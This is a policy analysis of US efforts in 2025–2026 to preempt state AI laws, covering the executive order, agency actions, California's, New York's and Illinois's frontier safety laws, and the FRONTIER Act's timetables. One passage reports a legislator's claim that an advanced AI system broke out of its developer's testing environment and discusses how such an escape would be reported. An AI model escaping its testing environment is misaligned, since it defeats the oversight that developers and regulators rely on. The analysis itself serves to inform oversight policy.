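On July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strike the provision, with only Thom Tillis of North Carolina opposed. Opposition to preemption was weaker than the margin suggests, because even Cruz voted to strike once the compromise had collapsed. But a few days earlier, 17 Republican governors, led by Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, had asked congressional leaders to drop the provision.

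### The defense bill

House Republican leaders tried again to stop state AI laws in November 2025, this time through the defense authorization bill, which Congress passes every year and often fills with unrelated measures. On November 18, Trump asked Congress to put a single federal AI standard in that bill or pass one separately. The promise was now the standard itself rather than time to write one, but the leaders released no text.

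In late November, 36 attorneys general wrote to oppose the plan. Governor Ron DeSantis of Florida, a Republican, said that taking AI regulation away from the states would be a subsidy to big technology companies. In early December Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, said Republicans would look for another bill to carry the provision, and later that month Congress passed the defense bill without it.

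### The order of December 11, 2025

Trump signed *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) on December 11, before the Senate had voted on the final defense bill. The order called on Congress to create a "minimally burdensome national standard" that would override conflicting state laws, protect children, prevent censorship and respect copyright. "Until such a national standard exists", Trump wrote, his administration would act against the most "onerous" state laws. Like the House bill, the order sought to remove state laws before a federal standard was in place.

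A president generally cannot override state laws by executive order, and Bullock, in an analysis for the research group LawAI, notes that Trump did not claim to. Trump instead told federal agencies to make state AI laws harder to pass and enforce. Bullock considers "federal framework" a euphemism in this debate, because voters like the idea of federal AI rules much more than the idea of stopping state ones. By his reading, only two of the order's nine sections deal with possible new federal policy.

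| Task | Who had to do it | Deadline | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sue states over AI laws | Justice Department task force | Set up by January 10, 2026 | Set up in January; no sign of suits by mid-June |
| List "onerous" state laws | Commerce Department | March 11, 2026 | Unpublished in late April |
| Set conditions on remaining broadband money | Commerce Department | March 11, 2026 | Partial notice on September 3 |
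| Consider limits on other grants | All agencies | None | No sign of withheld money by mid-June |
| Open a proceeding on a federal disclosure standard | Federal Communications Commission (FCC) | 90 days after the list | Still waiting for the list in late April |
| Explain when the ban on deception overrides state laws | Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | March 11, 2026 | Draft on July 1 |
| Recommend legislation | White House advisers | None | Released in March |

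Axios' *Trump's missed AI deadlines* (2026) reported on April 24 that agencies had completed none of the three tasks due on March 11. A White House official promised more progress in the coming weeks and months. The FTC issued only a draft, 112 days late, which is a short delay for a federal agency. In the earlier cases, slow agencies left the public without replacement protections. Here the agencies were late in removing protections, so state laws stayed in force.

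### Lawsuits against the states

The Justice Department created its AI Litigation Task Force in January 2026 (JD Supra, *March 2026*). The task force's "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws (Ropes & Gray, *Examining the Landscape and Limitations of the Federal Push*, 2026). Trump suggested two main arguments for it to use.

One argument is that state AI laws unconstitutionally burden interstate commerce. The Constitution gives Congress power over that commerce, and courts have inferred that states may not unduly obstruct it, a doctrine known as the dormant commerce clause. In 2023, in a case about pork, the Supreme Court held that a state law generally does not violate the doctrine unless it deliberately favors the state's own businesses. Even supporters of the argument usually accept that the main AI laws do not deliberately favor in-state businesses.

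They rely instead on a 1970 decision against an Arizona rule requiring cantaloupes grown in the state to be packed there. The Court said in that case that a neutral law fails if its burden on commerce is "clearly excessive" compared with its local benefits. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz has argued that New York's RAISE Act, a safety law for developers of advanced AI, is unlikely to improve safety substantially. Bullock replies that this is a policy judgment, and that the state's legislature made the opposite one by a large majority. He expects the best-known state AI laws to survive, though a law that exempted in-state developers might not.

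The other argument is that existing federal rules already override the state laws. There are few federal rules on AI for state laws to conflict with, however. Trump acted because there was no national standard, and the lack of one also weakens his lawyers' case. Truck manufacturers had a similar problem in *Myrick*, where the Supreme Court refused to treat the absence of a brake standard as a form of regulation.

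By mid-June the White House had given no indication that it had sued a state or withheld money over an AI law, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026). In August the Justice Department filed a statement of interest, which gives a court the government's views, in support of a lawsuit by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, according to Raw Story's *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban* (2026). xAI is challenging Minnesota's ban on "nudification" technology, which makes fake nude images of people.

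The White House had said it would not target state laws that protect consumers and children. But the order exempts child safety laws only from the legislation that Trump's advisers were to recommend, not from lawsuits or the loss of grants.

### Twenty billion dollars on hold

Bullock thought the funding conditions were the part of the order most likely to influence states. The Commerce Department had told states in June 2025 that they could no longer count on BEAD money for anything except building networks, which left about $21 billion unassigned. Trump ordered the department to deny this money to states with "onerous" AI laws, "to the maximum extent allowed by Federal law".

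It is unclear how far the law lets the department withhold broadband money from states because of their AI laws. Congress set a formula for dividing the money and did not authorize the department to withhold it for unrelated reasons. According to Lawfare, Trump cited the parts of the broadband law that cover approving states' plans and using the money, and argued that differing AI laws threaten broadband construction. Bullock finds this argument hard to take seriously, because a law requiring AI companies to publish safety plans would not affect anyone laying cable.

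In a comparable case, the Department of Transportation required states to help enforce immigration law in exchange for grants. In November 2025 a federal judge in Rhode Island held that the condition exceeded the department's authority, was arbitrary, and violated the limits on Congress's spending power. But the broadband law exempts the Commerce Department's BEAD decisions from the usual ban on arbitrary action. In suits brought under that law, it also requires judges to uphold those decisions unless they involve fraud, corruption or misconduct. States could try to avoid these rules by arguing that the Commerce Department had no authority to act at all.

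A state could win such a lawsuit and still wait years for its money, so the threat is strongest against the states that need the money most. Many of those states have Republican governments that would also rather not fight the president.

The department has been slow to say how it will distribute the money. Broadband Breakfast's *Lutnick Aiming for Non-Deployment Guidance ‘Over the Next Two Months’* reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told senators he was aiming for guidance within two months, and that an aide had said earlier that the department would target only a handful of state laws. Roll Call's *Billions in rural broadband funds still on hold* (2026) reports that on June 30 Arielle Roth, who runs the program, promised guidance "this summer" for about $20 billion.

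A September 3 notice sent some of the remaining BEAD funds to a new round of bidding and left other uses for later (Neenan, 2026, *Some Remaining BEAD Funds to be Used on New Bidding Round*). The next day, the department indicated that more guidance was not coming soon (Neenan, 2026, *More Non-Deployment Guidance Not Coming Soon, NTIA Says*). States were still waiting when senators pressed the department at the end of the month (Keith, 2026, *Senators Press NTIA on BEAD Non-Deployment Funds*).

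This delay affected states whether or not they had passed AI laws. Telecompetitor reports that about 160 state legislators from both parties asked the department to release the money. The department had frozen it six months before Trump's order, so the AI condition cannot be the only cause of the delay.

The order also told every agency to consider similar conditions on its discretionary grants. These grants make up more than a quarter of the roughly $1 trillion that the federal government gives states and localities each year. Whether an agency can legally withhold a grant depends on the wording of the program, and Bullock expects that agencies will be unable to withhold most of them.

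### The FTC's theory of deception

On July 1, 2026, the FTC (2026) proposed its policy statement on a 2 to 0 vote and asked for public comments by July 31. It relied on the federal ban on deceptive business practices, and Inside Privacy's *FTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy* (2026) sets out the reasoning:

- AI companies tell customers, openly or by implication, that their systems aim to be accurate and objective.
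- A company that secretly steers its system toward some other goal therefore deceives them.
- A state law that makes the company liable for discriminatory results gives it a reason to steer.
- Federal law may override a state law that requires such deception.

The FTC named Colorado's AI law as an example and wrote that such a law is "impliedly preempted to the extent it conflicts with a ...". By then Colorado had repealed the act that Trump criticized in his order and adopted a narrower one. The FTC's objection also covers the new act, according to Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law, but the FTC Says That's Not Enough* (2026).

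Suppose a company sells software that ranks job applicants and adjusts the software to keep it from unlawfully marking down older people. Under the FTC's theory, the company may be deceiving employers who expected an unadjusted ranking. But the FTC also suggests that a clear and prominent notice may prevent the deception. If so, the company can obey both laws by telling its customers about the adjustment, and a court would have little reason to find a conflict.

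Bullock also argued that Colorado's original act prohibited only discrimination that was already unlawful, so it could require a false answer only if some other valid law did. He found no case in which the FTC had used its ban on deception to override a state's civil rights or consumer protection law. A policy statement generally cannot override state law on its own, though companies could cite it when they sue.

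The FTC's AI policy proposal drew objections from both sides of the preemption debate. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF (2026) filed joint comments opposing it. In *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal*, Noble and Tsukayama (2026) argue that the government should not be the arbiter of truth. The R Street Institute, a free-market group that wants Congress to override state AI laws, warned that the FTC could open a "Pandora's Box" by policing what AI systems say.

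The FCC has an even weaker legal basis for preempting state AI laws, because it regulates telecommunications and AI is not a telecommunications service. Lawrence Spiwak, a legal scholar who strongly supports preemption, called the attempt to use the FCC's statute for this purpose "a Quixotic exercise in futility".

### The White House framework of March 2026

In March 2026, the White House published recommendations to Congress that gave the most complete account of what the federal government would offer in return. The recommendations were not a bill, and Axios described them as a four-page list of priorities rather than a concrete plan.

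Under the framework, Congress would override state AI laws that impose "undue burdens", according to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*. States could not regulate AI development at all, because the White House considers it an "inherently interstate phenomenon". They also could not penalize developers when other people use their models to break the law. States would keep their general laws on fraud, consumer protection and child safety, their control over where companies build data centers, and their decisions about using AI in policing and schools.

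In return, the White House proposed some federal protections. Services that minors are likely to use would have to check users' ages and reduce the risks of sexual exploitation and self-harm. Congress would shield households from higher electricity bills caused by data centers and strengthen action against AI scams. It would rely on existing agencies and industry-led standards rather than create a new AI regulator.

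The exchange is therefore uneven. For children, the framework offers a federal duty and lets states enforce their general laws, but it would take away states' power to regulate AI development. Biometric Update's account mentions no federal safety duty for frontier developers to replace that power. California and New York both require these developers to have protocols for preventing catastrophes, such as an attack with a biological weapon.

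The same day, Democrats introduced a bill to protect states' power to regulate AI. Representative Don Beyer of Virginia, one of its sponsors, said the White House wanted to kill state laws "without setting even minimally acceptable federal guardrails". Several bills in Congress do contain federal duties, including a draft that Blackburn released that day.

In September Attorney General Todd Blanche, whose department runs the litigation task force, said that no new federal AI law was needed (Charles 2026, *Attorney General Todd Blanche Rejects New AI Laws*). In November his department set up a separate task force to coordinate criminal and civil cases involving AI (Dille 2026, *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse*). Prosecutors can punish fraud and hacking under existing law, but such prosecutions do not replace a state law that requires a developer to plan for accidents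 before releasing a model.

### The argument over the patchwork

Supporters of preemption first point to the volume of state legislation. The White House counted more than 1,000 AI bills in state legislatures when Trump signed his order (HSToday's *White House Issues Executive Order to Establish National Framework*). In July 2026, R Street Institute's *R Street Comment on FTC "Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy"* cited a tracking service's count of more than 1,800 pending measures, the vast majority of them in the states. States enacted 145 AI-related laws in 2025, over 50 percent more than the year before, according to data from the tracking firm MultiState published by S&P Global.

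These counts measure legislative activity better than regulatory burden, because most bills never pass and the totals cover anything related to AI. R Street accepts that some of the pending measures don't regulate anyone, though it thinks most do.

Estimates of the cost are scarcer, and Trump's order gave none. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group for large technology companies, estimated in 2025 that a ten-year moratorium would improve the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035, mostly because faster growth would bring in more tax. That figure depends on how much state laws would slow the use of AI, which was largely guesswork when few of them had taken effect. It also comes from an interested party and doesn't measure what companies spend on compliance.

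R Street's strongest argument is that a company cannot build fifty versions of the same model, so the strictest large state sets the rule for everyone. The group calls this the "Sacramento effect", after California's capital. Nash would count it as a cost that crosses state borders. The argument resembles the case for a single national spam law, and it is stronger for rules on how companies train models than for rules on how local employers use them.

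But the Sacramento effect also undercuts the complaint about fifty sets of rules. If every company follows California's rules, each has only one set to follow, and its real objection is that those rules are strict. As with spam, a national standard would remove the cross-border problem, however strict or lenient it was.

Supporters also say small companies suffer most because they have fewer lawyers to track the rules. This argument is plausible for laws like Colorado's original act, which covered many ordinary businesses that use AI to make decisions. It applies much less to California's and New York's safety laws, which cover developers of large advanced models.

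The argument about China is harder to test because the state laws are too recent to have produced much evidence either way. R Street warns that conflicting state rules could delay new products and make the United States less attractive for AI development. That concern is reasonable, but it would apply equally to a burdensome federal law.

Some Democrats accept much of this argument. Colorado's governor, Jared Polis, signed his state's AI act in 2024 while asking for a federal solution. When the House moratorium came up, his office told the Reason Foundation that the best outcome would be a strong national policy that superseded state law (Reason Foundation's *Governor Polis signed Colorado's restrictive AI law but supports a federal moratorium*). The House bill did not contain such a policy.

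The attorneys general and the Republican governors argued that until Congress acts, only the states can respond to new harms. Child safety and AI safety groups opposed the moratorium for similar reasons. Many of these opponents would accept a federal law that set minimum standards and let states exceed them.

### What the states did next

States kept legislating after the order. ABC News reported in June that legislators had introduced more AI bills than in the previous year, and that Republicans were among the sponsors. Its source was the Future of Privacy Forum, a nonprofit whose members include companies. States led by both parties restricted how chatbots may interact with people, especially children.

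Illinois legislators sent the governor a bill that built on the California and New York safety laws and also required developers to hire an independent auditor to check whether they follow their own safety policies. The vote was nearly unanimous, with Republicans supporting the bill despite Trump's order. The bill's sponsor, Mary Edly-Allen, said "we're pretty independent" when asked about Trump's threat.

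The Illinois bill gives some support to each side of the patchwork argument. The three laws share a common core, so a developer that complies with California's law has already done much of what Illinois requires. But the Illinois bill also requires an audit, and another state could add a different requirement. A developer can still comply with all of them by meeting the strictest version of each requirement.

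States did retreat from broad laws against AI bias. Colorado replaced its act in May 2026, weeks before it was due to take effect. Trump's order had singled out that act, but it may not have caused the change, because Polis had been unhappy with the act since he signed it. Governors in other states had also blocked broad AI bills they thought too hard on the industry.

The White House may have had more influence through private pressure. Axios reported that officials were calling legislators in Republican states to press for changes to AI bills the White House disliked. Such calls need no legal authority and leave no decision for a court to review, so their effect is difficult to measure. They may help explain why some bills became narrower, even though the total number of bills rose.

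States have also used laws that do not mention AI. On October 14, 2026, attorneys general from eight states filed coordinated lawsuits against OpenAI (Zweifel-Keegan, *The state enforcement playbook is already spreading beyond social media*). They allege that the company violated state bans on unfair and deceptive practices by marketing ChatGPT as safe while rushing its safety testing.

The White House framework would leave general laws like these in place, so the eight states could probably have brought their cases even if Congress had adopted it. But such a lawsuit has to show that a company misled the public. It cannot require a developer to write a safety plan in advance or submit to an audit, which only the AI-specific state laws do.

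## The federal AI bills of 2026

The White House framework of March 2026 would have ended states' power to regulate AI development without imposing a federal safety duty on frontier developers. Over the next few months, members of Congress drafted bills that contained such duties. Two House bills would have copied much of what California, New York and Illinois require into federal law and barred states from regulating the same subjects. Under both, states would have lost that power on the day of enactment, but most of the federal duties would have started a year or more later.

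### What the three state laws require

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 53 in September 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026, according to Center Forward (2026), a centrist policy group. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The Illinois legislature passed SB 315 in May 2026. Illinois laws passed that early take effect the next January 1 unless they set another date. By October, *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market research group, counted all three as enacted law.

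The laws apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Most of the duties fall on large frontier developers, meaning companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Each company must publish and follow a safety framework explaining how it tests whether a model could cause a catastrophe, what safeguards it uses and how it decides whether to release the model. A catastrophe is, roughly, a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage. Developers must also publish a report on each new model when they release it.

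The laws differ mostly in their details, as the comparison in Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* makes clear.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published safety framework | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Report on each new model | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Time to report a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Independent audit | No | No | Yes |
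| Filings on who owns the company | No | Yes | Yes |
| Whistleblower protections | Yes | No | Yes |
| Highest penalty | $1 million per violation | $3 million for repeat violations | $3 million for repeat violations |

Phillips-Robins and Singer (2026), in *With the RAISE Act, New York Aligns With California on Frontier AI*, describe the differences between the California and New York laws as minor but meaningful and their convergence as overwhelming. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds the same pattern in Michigan and Massachusetts bills and sees an emerging consensus on published safety frameworks.

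The similarity of the state rules helps both sides of the preemption debate. Congress could combine them into one federal law fairly easily, but developers can also follow them side by side at a lower cost than if the rules differed more. California is still working out how to apply its law, and Ziosi (2026) argues in *Trust but Verify* that the state's choices will affect how other governments regulate AI.

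### Section 121 of the June draft

In early June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). Section 121 would bar states for three years from having or enforcing any law "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model".

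Commentators disagreed about whether the draft would reach the three state laws. The law firm DLA Piper wrote in *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) that it could reach all of them. The Future of Privacy Forum expected it to affect them more than any other state laws. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported that the draft "would not override" a group of recent state measures that included Illinois's SB 315.

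The draft's definition of "development" mostly settles the question. It covers what a developer does with a model before deployment, including "evaluating and deciding, prior to deployment," whether the model meets safety thresholds. A safety framework governs exactly those decisions. The draft spares state laws on activities "upon or after" deployment, general laws, and injury claims under common law. Applied to each duty, the wording gives these results:

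| State duty | Effect of section 121 | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Overridden | It governs testing and release decisions before deployment |
| Illinois's audit | Mostly overridden | It checks whether the developer follows its framework |
| Report on a new model | Probably survives | The duty arises at deployment, though much of the report describes earlier tests |
| Incident reports | Survive for released models, probably not for models still in training | Deployment is the dividing line |
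| Whistleblower protections and ownership filings | Probably survive | They regulate employment and company records |

The draft would therefore override the core of all three laws and leave some of their less central provisions in place. Its sponsors seem to have intended this, since the section's heading refers to the "federalization" of state laws on model development. Trahan's office used the same word for the three frontier laws, Roll Call reported, and said that the draft would preempt AB 2013, a California law on disclosing training data. The Washington Examiner was right about the other measures it discussed, such as New York's law on AI in advertising.

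A drafting error could have given the states back some of their power. Elsewhere in the draft, deploying a model means making it available to a third party, but Section 121 has its own definition, which omits the third party. A state could argue that a company deploys a model as soon as its own employees start using it, and that state rules on internal use survive from that point.

### One empty year out of three

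The ban would begin when the president signed the bill. Large developers would have a year from that date to publish a federal safety framework and hire a licensed outside auditor. The draft required the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a Commerce Department body, to write the licensing rules but set no deadline. If the rules were not ready in time, developers would have no licensed auditors to hire.

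The ban, the framework duty and the audit duty would all end three years after enactment unless Congress renewed them. Large developers could go without any framework law in the first year and would have a federal one in the second and third. Without renewal, the state laws would then apply again. If the state duties provide one unit of benefit a year, they would provide three over the period, so the federal duties would have to provide at least 1.5 a year over their two years to match them. This calculation leaves out the burden of differing state rules and the parts of the state laws that would survive the ban.

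The best feature of the design is that the federal duties and the ban on state rules would end on the same date. Supporters of safety rules would want Congress to renew the duties, companies would want it to renew the ban, and if Congress did nothing, the states would get their power back. Under the ten-year moratorium of 2025, companies would have had no reason to return to Congress for a decade.

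Obernolte and Trahan presented the draft as "the start of a serious national conversation". Industry, civil society groups and labor objected to it, according to the Washington Examiner, and a safety group told Roll Call that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. The Institute for Law & AI noted that the draft's transparency rules resembled those of California and New York and that it authorized $100 million a year for the federal center. But the institute advised Congress not to pass the draft as it stood, and asked for narrower preemption and stronger federal powers.

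On June 2 OpenAI, one of the companies that the state laws regulate, proposed a similar exchange in a blueprint that the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) annotated. Under this "reverse federalism", Congress would write the California, New York and Illinois rules into federal law and then preempt the states. The proposal fits Hills's account of car manufacturers.

### The FRONTIER Act

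On July 23 Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower and more detailed bill, H.R. 9925, with two more sponsors from each party. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) divides frontier developers into three tiers, and each tier adds duties to those below it:

- Any company that trains a model above 10²⁶ operations must publish a report when it releases a new model and tell the Commerce Department about critical safety incidents.
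- A large developer has had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI over the past three years. It must also publish and follow a safety framework, hire an independent auditor every year to check that it does so, and register with the department.
- A very large developer has had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI over the same period. It must also hire a government-licensed assessor to judge whether its safeguards are good enough.

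The assessment goes further than Illinois's audit of whether a company kept its promises, because assessors would judge whether the promises were adequate. Under the bill, safeguards are adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Assessors would report at least every six months.

The bill also gives the secretary of commerce power, from the day of enactment, to suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order lasts up to 45 days. A final order lasts 90 days, and the secretary can renew it after a new finding. Each violation could cost a company up to $10 million a day, and a willful one could bring ten years in prison. The state laws rely on disclosure, safety frameworks and incident reports, so the suspension power would add a good deal to what governments can do.

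In exchange, section 9 bars states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: disclosure about catastrophic risk, outside audits and assessments, and incident reporting. The ban has no delayed start and no expiration date. It covers fewer subjects than section 121. California's training-data law would probably survive, because the ban on state disclosure rules covers only disclosure about catastrophic risk. State whistleblower protections would probably survive too. States could also keep general laws, rules for businesses that use AI, laws protecting children, and rules for their own purchases of AI.

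### What "new" might mean

The bill does not define "new substantive obligations", and the fate of the three state laws depends on the phrase.

"New" might mean adopted after the federal law. SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 would then survive, and section 9 would only stop further state action, including any rules that New York later wrote under the RAISE Act. The change in wording since June supports this reading. Under section 121, no state could "establish, continue in effect, or enforce" a law, which plainly covers existing ones. In section 9, the sponsors wrote "adopt or enforce" and added the word "new". A lawyer for California would argue that they dropped "continue in effect" on purpose.

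"New" might instead mean additional to what federal law requires. California could then keep enforcing its framework duty, which closely matches the federal one, but Illinois might lose any part of its audit rule that goes beyond the federal audit. During the first year, the federal framework duty would be enacted but not yet apply, and a court would have to decide whether a state duty that applies sooner is "new".

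Or the phrase might cover any special duty that a state creates for AI developers beyond those they already have under general law. All three laws would then be preempted. Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* describes the clause as "aimed at closely related State frontier-safety statutes" and gives the three laws as examples.

Judges start from the words of a statute and give much less weight to a sponsor's explanation. The ordinary meaning of the words favors the reading that spares existing laws, as does the presumption against displacing state powers, where courts apply it. But a developer could cite the summary, and the words "adopt or enforce" would support its case. A state that kept enforcing its law would risk a lawsuit that could outlast the gap.

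### A timetable from March 1, 2027

Suppose the president signs the bill on March 1, 2027, the courts accept the sponsors' view that it overrides the three laws, and the Commerce Department licenses the first assessor six months after finishing its licensing rules. The table compares what happens if the department does everything on time with what happens if it is two years late.

| Step | Department on time | Department two years late |
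|---|---|---|
| States lose power over the three subjects | March 1, 2027 | March 1, 2027 |
| Reports on newly released models; emergency orders | March 1, 2027 | March 1, 2027 |
| Rules on frameworks and assessors; channel for incident reports | August 28, 2027 | August 28, 2029 |
| First licensed assessor (assumed) | February 28, 2028 | February 28, 2030 |
| Frameworks, audits and registration for large developers | March 1, 2028 | March 1, 2028 |
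| Very large developers must have hired an assessor | February 28, 2029 | February 28, 2031 |
| First assessment report | About August 2029 | About August 2031 |

**Frameworks.** The gap lasts a year regardless of how the department performs, because the duty is in the statute and its timing runs from enactment. Late rules would not postpone the frameworks, but would leave them without the department's minimum requirements. Companies' need for time to prepare, the usual reason for a delay, is a weak reason here because the largest developers have had to publish frameworks under California's law since January 2026.

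During the year when no law on frameworks would apply, a developer could weaken its framework or stop following it, though many would probably keep the ones they have. A state attorney general could still sue under general consumer law if a company broke its promises to the public, as eight states have alleged OpenAI did. The reports on new models would help only partly, because they must cover risk assessments carried out under the developer's framework, and a company without one might have little to report about risk.

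When the sponsors introduced the FRONTIER Act, Representative Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, said that one of the country's most advanced AI systems had just broken out of its developer's testing environment. She argued that such incidents should not be kept secret (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026).

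Suppose another system does the same on June 1, 2027. Losing control of a model counts as a critical safety incident, which the developer must report through the department's channel within 72 hours. But the department has until August 28 to set up that channel, and New York's 72-hour rule and California's 15-day rule would no longer apply. If the channel wasn't ready, the developer could legally keep the incident secret unless it threatened someone's life, in which case the developer would have to tell the police or another law enforcement agency within 24 hours. If the department were two years late, this gap in reporting could last until August 2029.

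**Assessments.** None of the three states requires an outside judgment of whether safeguards are adequate. A late start to federal assessments would therefore not displace an existing state rule, but other states could not introduce one in the meantime. Virginia, for example, passed a law in 2026 to study a licensing system for independent assessors, and section 9 would prevent it from requiring developers to use such an assessor.

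This duty is also the most vulnerable to delay. Very large developers need not hire an assessor until a year after the department licenses the first one that can take on work. The bill sets no date for that first license and has no hammer clause, which would impose a consequence if the department failed to act, so the duty might never begin. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* argues that a private market for independent assurance does not yet exist and will take time to develop. The group wants the government to do this work at first and hand it over later.

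Two years is a pessimistic guess, but 180 days is optimistic because the department would have to publish draft rules and take public comments in that time. Atherley puts the usual interval from draft to final rule at 500 to 600 days. If the department missed the deadline by 508 days, the average overrun Wu cites for significant actions, the rules would arrive in January 2029. On the same assumption about the first license, very large developers would have until July 2030 to hire an assessor.

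The bill lets state attorneys general sue under the federal law if they have opted in to receive reports. They opt in "pursuant to the regulations" that the department issues, but the department "may" write those regulations and has no deadline. Until it does, a company could argue that only the U.S. attorney general can enforce the framework and incident duties. A court might reject that argument, but the sponsors could remove it by changing "may" to "shall."

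The year with no duties in force looks small over a longer period. If the state duties are worth 1 unit a year, federal duties that start after one year need to be worth only about 1.11 units a year to match them over ten years. The emergency power alone might be worth that much to people who worry about catastrophe. The ban's permanence would matter more, because if a later administration stopped enforcing the federal duties, the states could not step back in, as they could when section 121 expired.

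### Companies that only one law covers

The federal bill and the state laws also define large developers differently. The state laws use annual revenue, while the FRONTIER Act mainly uses spending on AI. A company with $600 million in annual revenue that has trained one frontier model and spent $700 million on AI over three years would need a safety framework under the state laws. Under the federal bill it would never need one, though it would still have to publish model reports and report incidents.

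A heavily funded start-up with little revenue is in the opposite position. If it earned $60 million and spent $2 billion over three years, the federal framework duty would apply to it and the state ones would not. Given how much frontier models cost to train, the start-up may be the more dangerous of the two companies, and the federal test is probably the better one. But the department may only raise the federal thresholds. If training became much cheaper and companies below the thresholds could build dangerous models, only Congress could extend the duty to cover them. Section 9 would stop the states from covering them, because it applies to rules for any company that builds an AI model.

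### The case for the FRONTIER Act

The six sponsors made several arguments for the bill. Obernolte wanted to protect Americans from catastrophic risk while giving developers "clear rules of the road". Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican, stressed that the bill would regulate only a handful of companies and leave start-ups alone. Scott Peters, a California Democrat, preferred uniform standards to "a fifty-state patchwork", and said that researchers and civil society groups had helped improve the June draft.

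Suhas Subramanyan, a Virginia Democrat, called the situation "a four-alarm fire" and the bill "not perfect", but he wanted something that could pass this Congress and become law. His argument is a serious one for legislators who care more about safety than state power. Most states have no frontier law, and none can order a dangerous model off the market. A federal law with a one-year gap may be better than no federal law, particularly if the existing state laws survive.

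Americans for Responsible Innovation, by contrast, argues that a federal framework must not preempt any state law on frontier AI unless it meets certain minimum conditions, and that preemption should be narrow even then. The FRONTIER Act would meet part of the group's test for outside assurance, since the government would license assessors. It would fail another part, because nobody would assess safeguards until private firms were ready.

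These positions are closer than they seem, because the sponsors could have shortened the gap in protection without giving up uniformity. They could have ended each state duty on the day the matching federal duty began. Congress did something similar for vehicles in 1966, but neither House bill contained such a condition.

### The Senate talks

In the Senate, John Thune (the Republican majority leader), Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar (a Minnesota Democrat) took part in talks on a separate bill. On September 10, senators from both parties seemed ready to introduce it within a week (Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*). A day later they disagreed about how far to go, though the bill remained the most likely route to a law that year (Gold, 2026, *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*).

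The draft under discussion would have given AI companies a duty of care, a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to prevent harm. Stan reported that it also included the power to block unsafe models and would have overridden state laws. A duty of care can take effect at once because no agency has to write rules first, but companies would not know exactly what it required until courts or regulators applied it to real cases. Under the FRONTIER Act, by contrast, companies would know most of what they had to do but would not have to do it for a year.

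By September 29 the talks had stalled. Everett and Gold reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (2026) that it was unclear whether senators could even introduce a bill before the November election.

### Anthropic's draft

On October 16 Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, had been circulating in Congress. According to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (The Next Web, 2026), the bill would not have required outside evaluators to have a license, and the government could have blocked a model only by showing a court that it presented an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill would also have overridden some state laws.

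Safety advocates called Anthropic's draft weaker than the main bill already before Congress. In an emergency, the FRONTIER Act would let the secretary of commerce stop a model first and defend the decision afterward, while Anthropic's draft would require the government to persuade a judge first. Requiring a judge's approval guards against political misuse of the power, but a hearing takes time that an imminent catastrophe might not allow.

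Dropping the license could also let assessments start sooner, because the FRONTIER Act's licensing requirement makes them wait for the Commerce Department. But nobody would check in advance whether the evaluators were competent or independent of the companies they evaluated.

Anthropic said its wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that it would rewrite it. The FRONTIER Act had the same problem. A company that wants uniform rules has its own reason to avoid vague wording, which leads to the kind of litigation that followed ERISA.

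### The November proposals

After the election, some of the bills' supporters moved away from a federal ceiling. Trahan proposed changing the FRONTIER Act so that states could keep stricter laws. On November 19 Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs, a California Democrat, and Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, published the outline of another bill, the SAFE AI Act, which would also let states keep stricter laws. Jacobs' office stressed in its announcement, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), that both parties supported the bill, but one Republican is little support for a bill that needs votes from both parties.

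A federal floor that left state laws in place would change the timetable more than any new deadline could. If the law took effect on March 1, 2027, California's and New York's frameworks and incident reports would continue. If the federal reporting channel opened two years late, people would go without the extra protection of a federal report, but the state reports would still arrive. If the department never licensed an assessor, Virginia could still license its own.

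Companies would give up the uniformity that drew them to a federal law. They might have to report one incident to four governments and pay for both an Illinois audit and a federal one. The word "stricter" could also cause disputes. A 72-hour deadline is plainly stricter than a 15-day one, but an audit by any qualified firm is harder to compare with an assessment by a licensed one because they serve different purposes. A bill that let states add "any" further requirement would avoid that argument but make the rules even less uniform.

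Obernolte and the other Republican sponsors had supported the bill partly because it would prevent a patchwork of state laws. If Trahan's change lost their votes, Congress might pass nothing, and the three state laws would stay as they are. That outcome is acceptable to someone who prefers those laws to the July bill. Supporters of the emergency power would lose more, because no state law offers a substitute.

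### Before the new Congress

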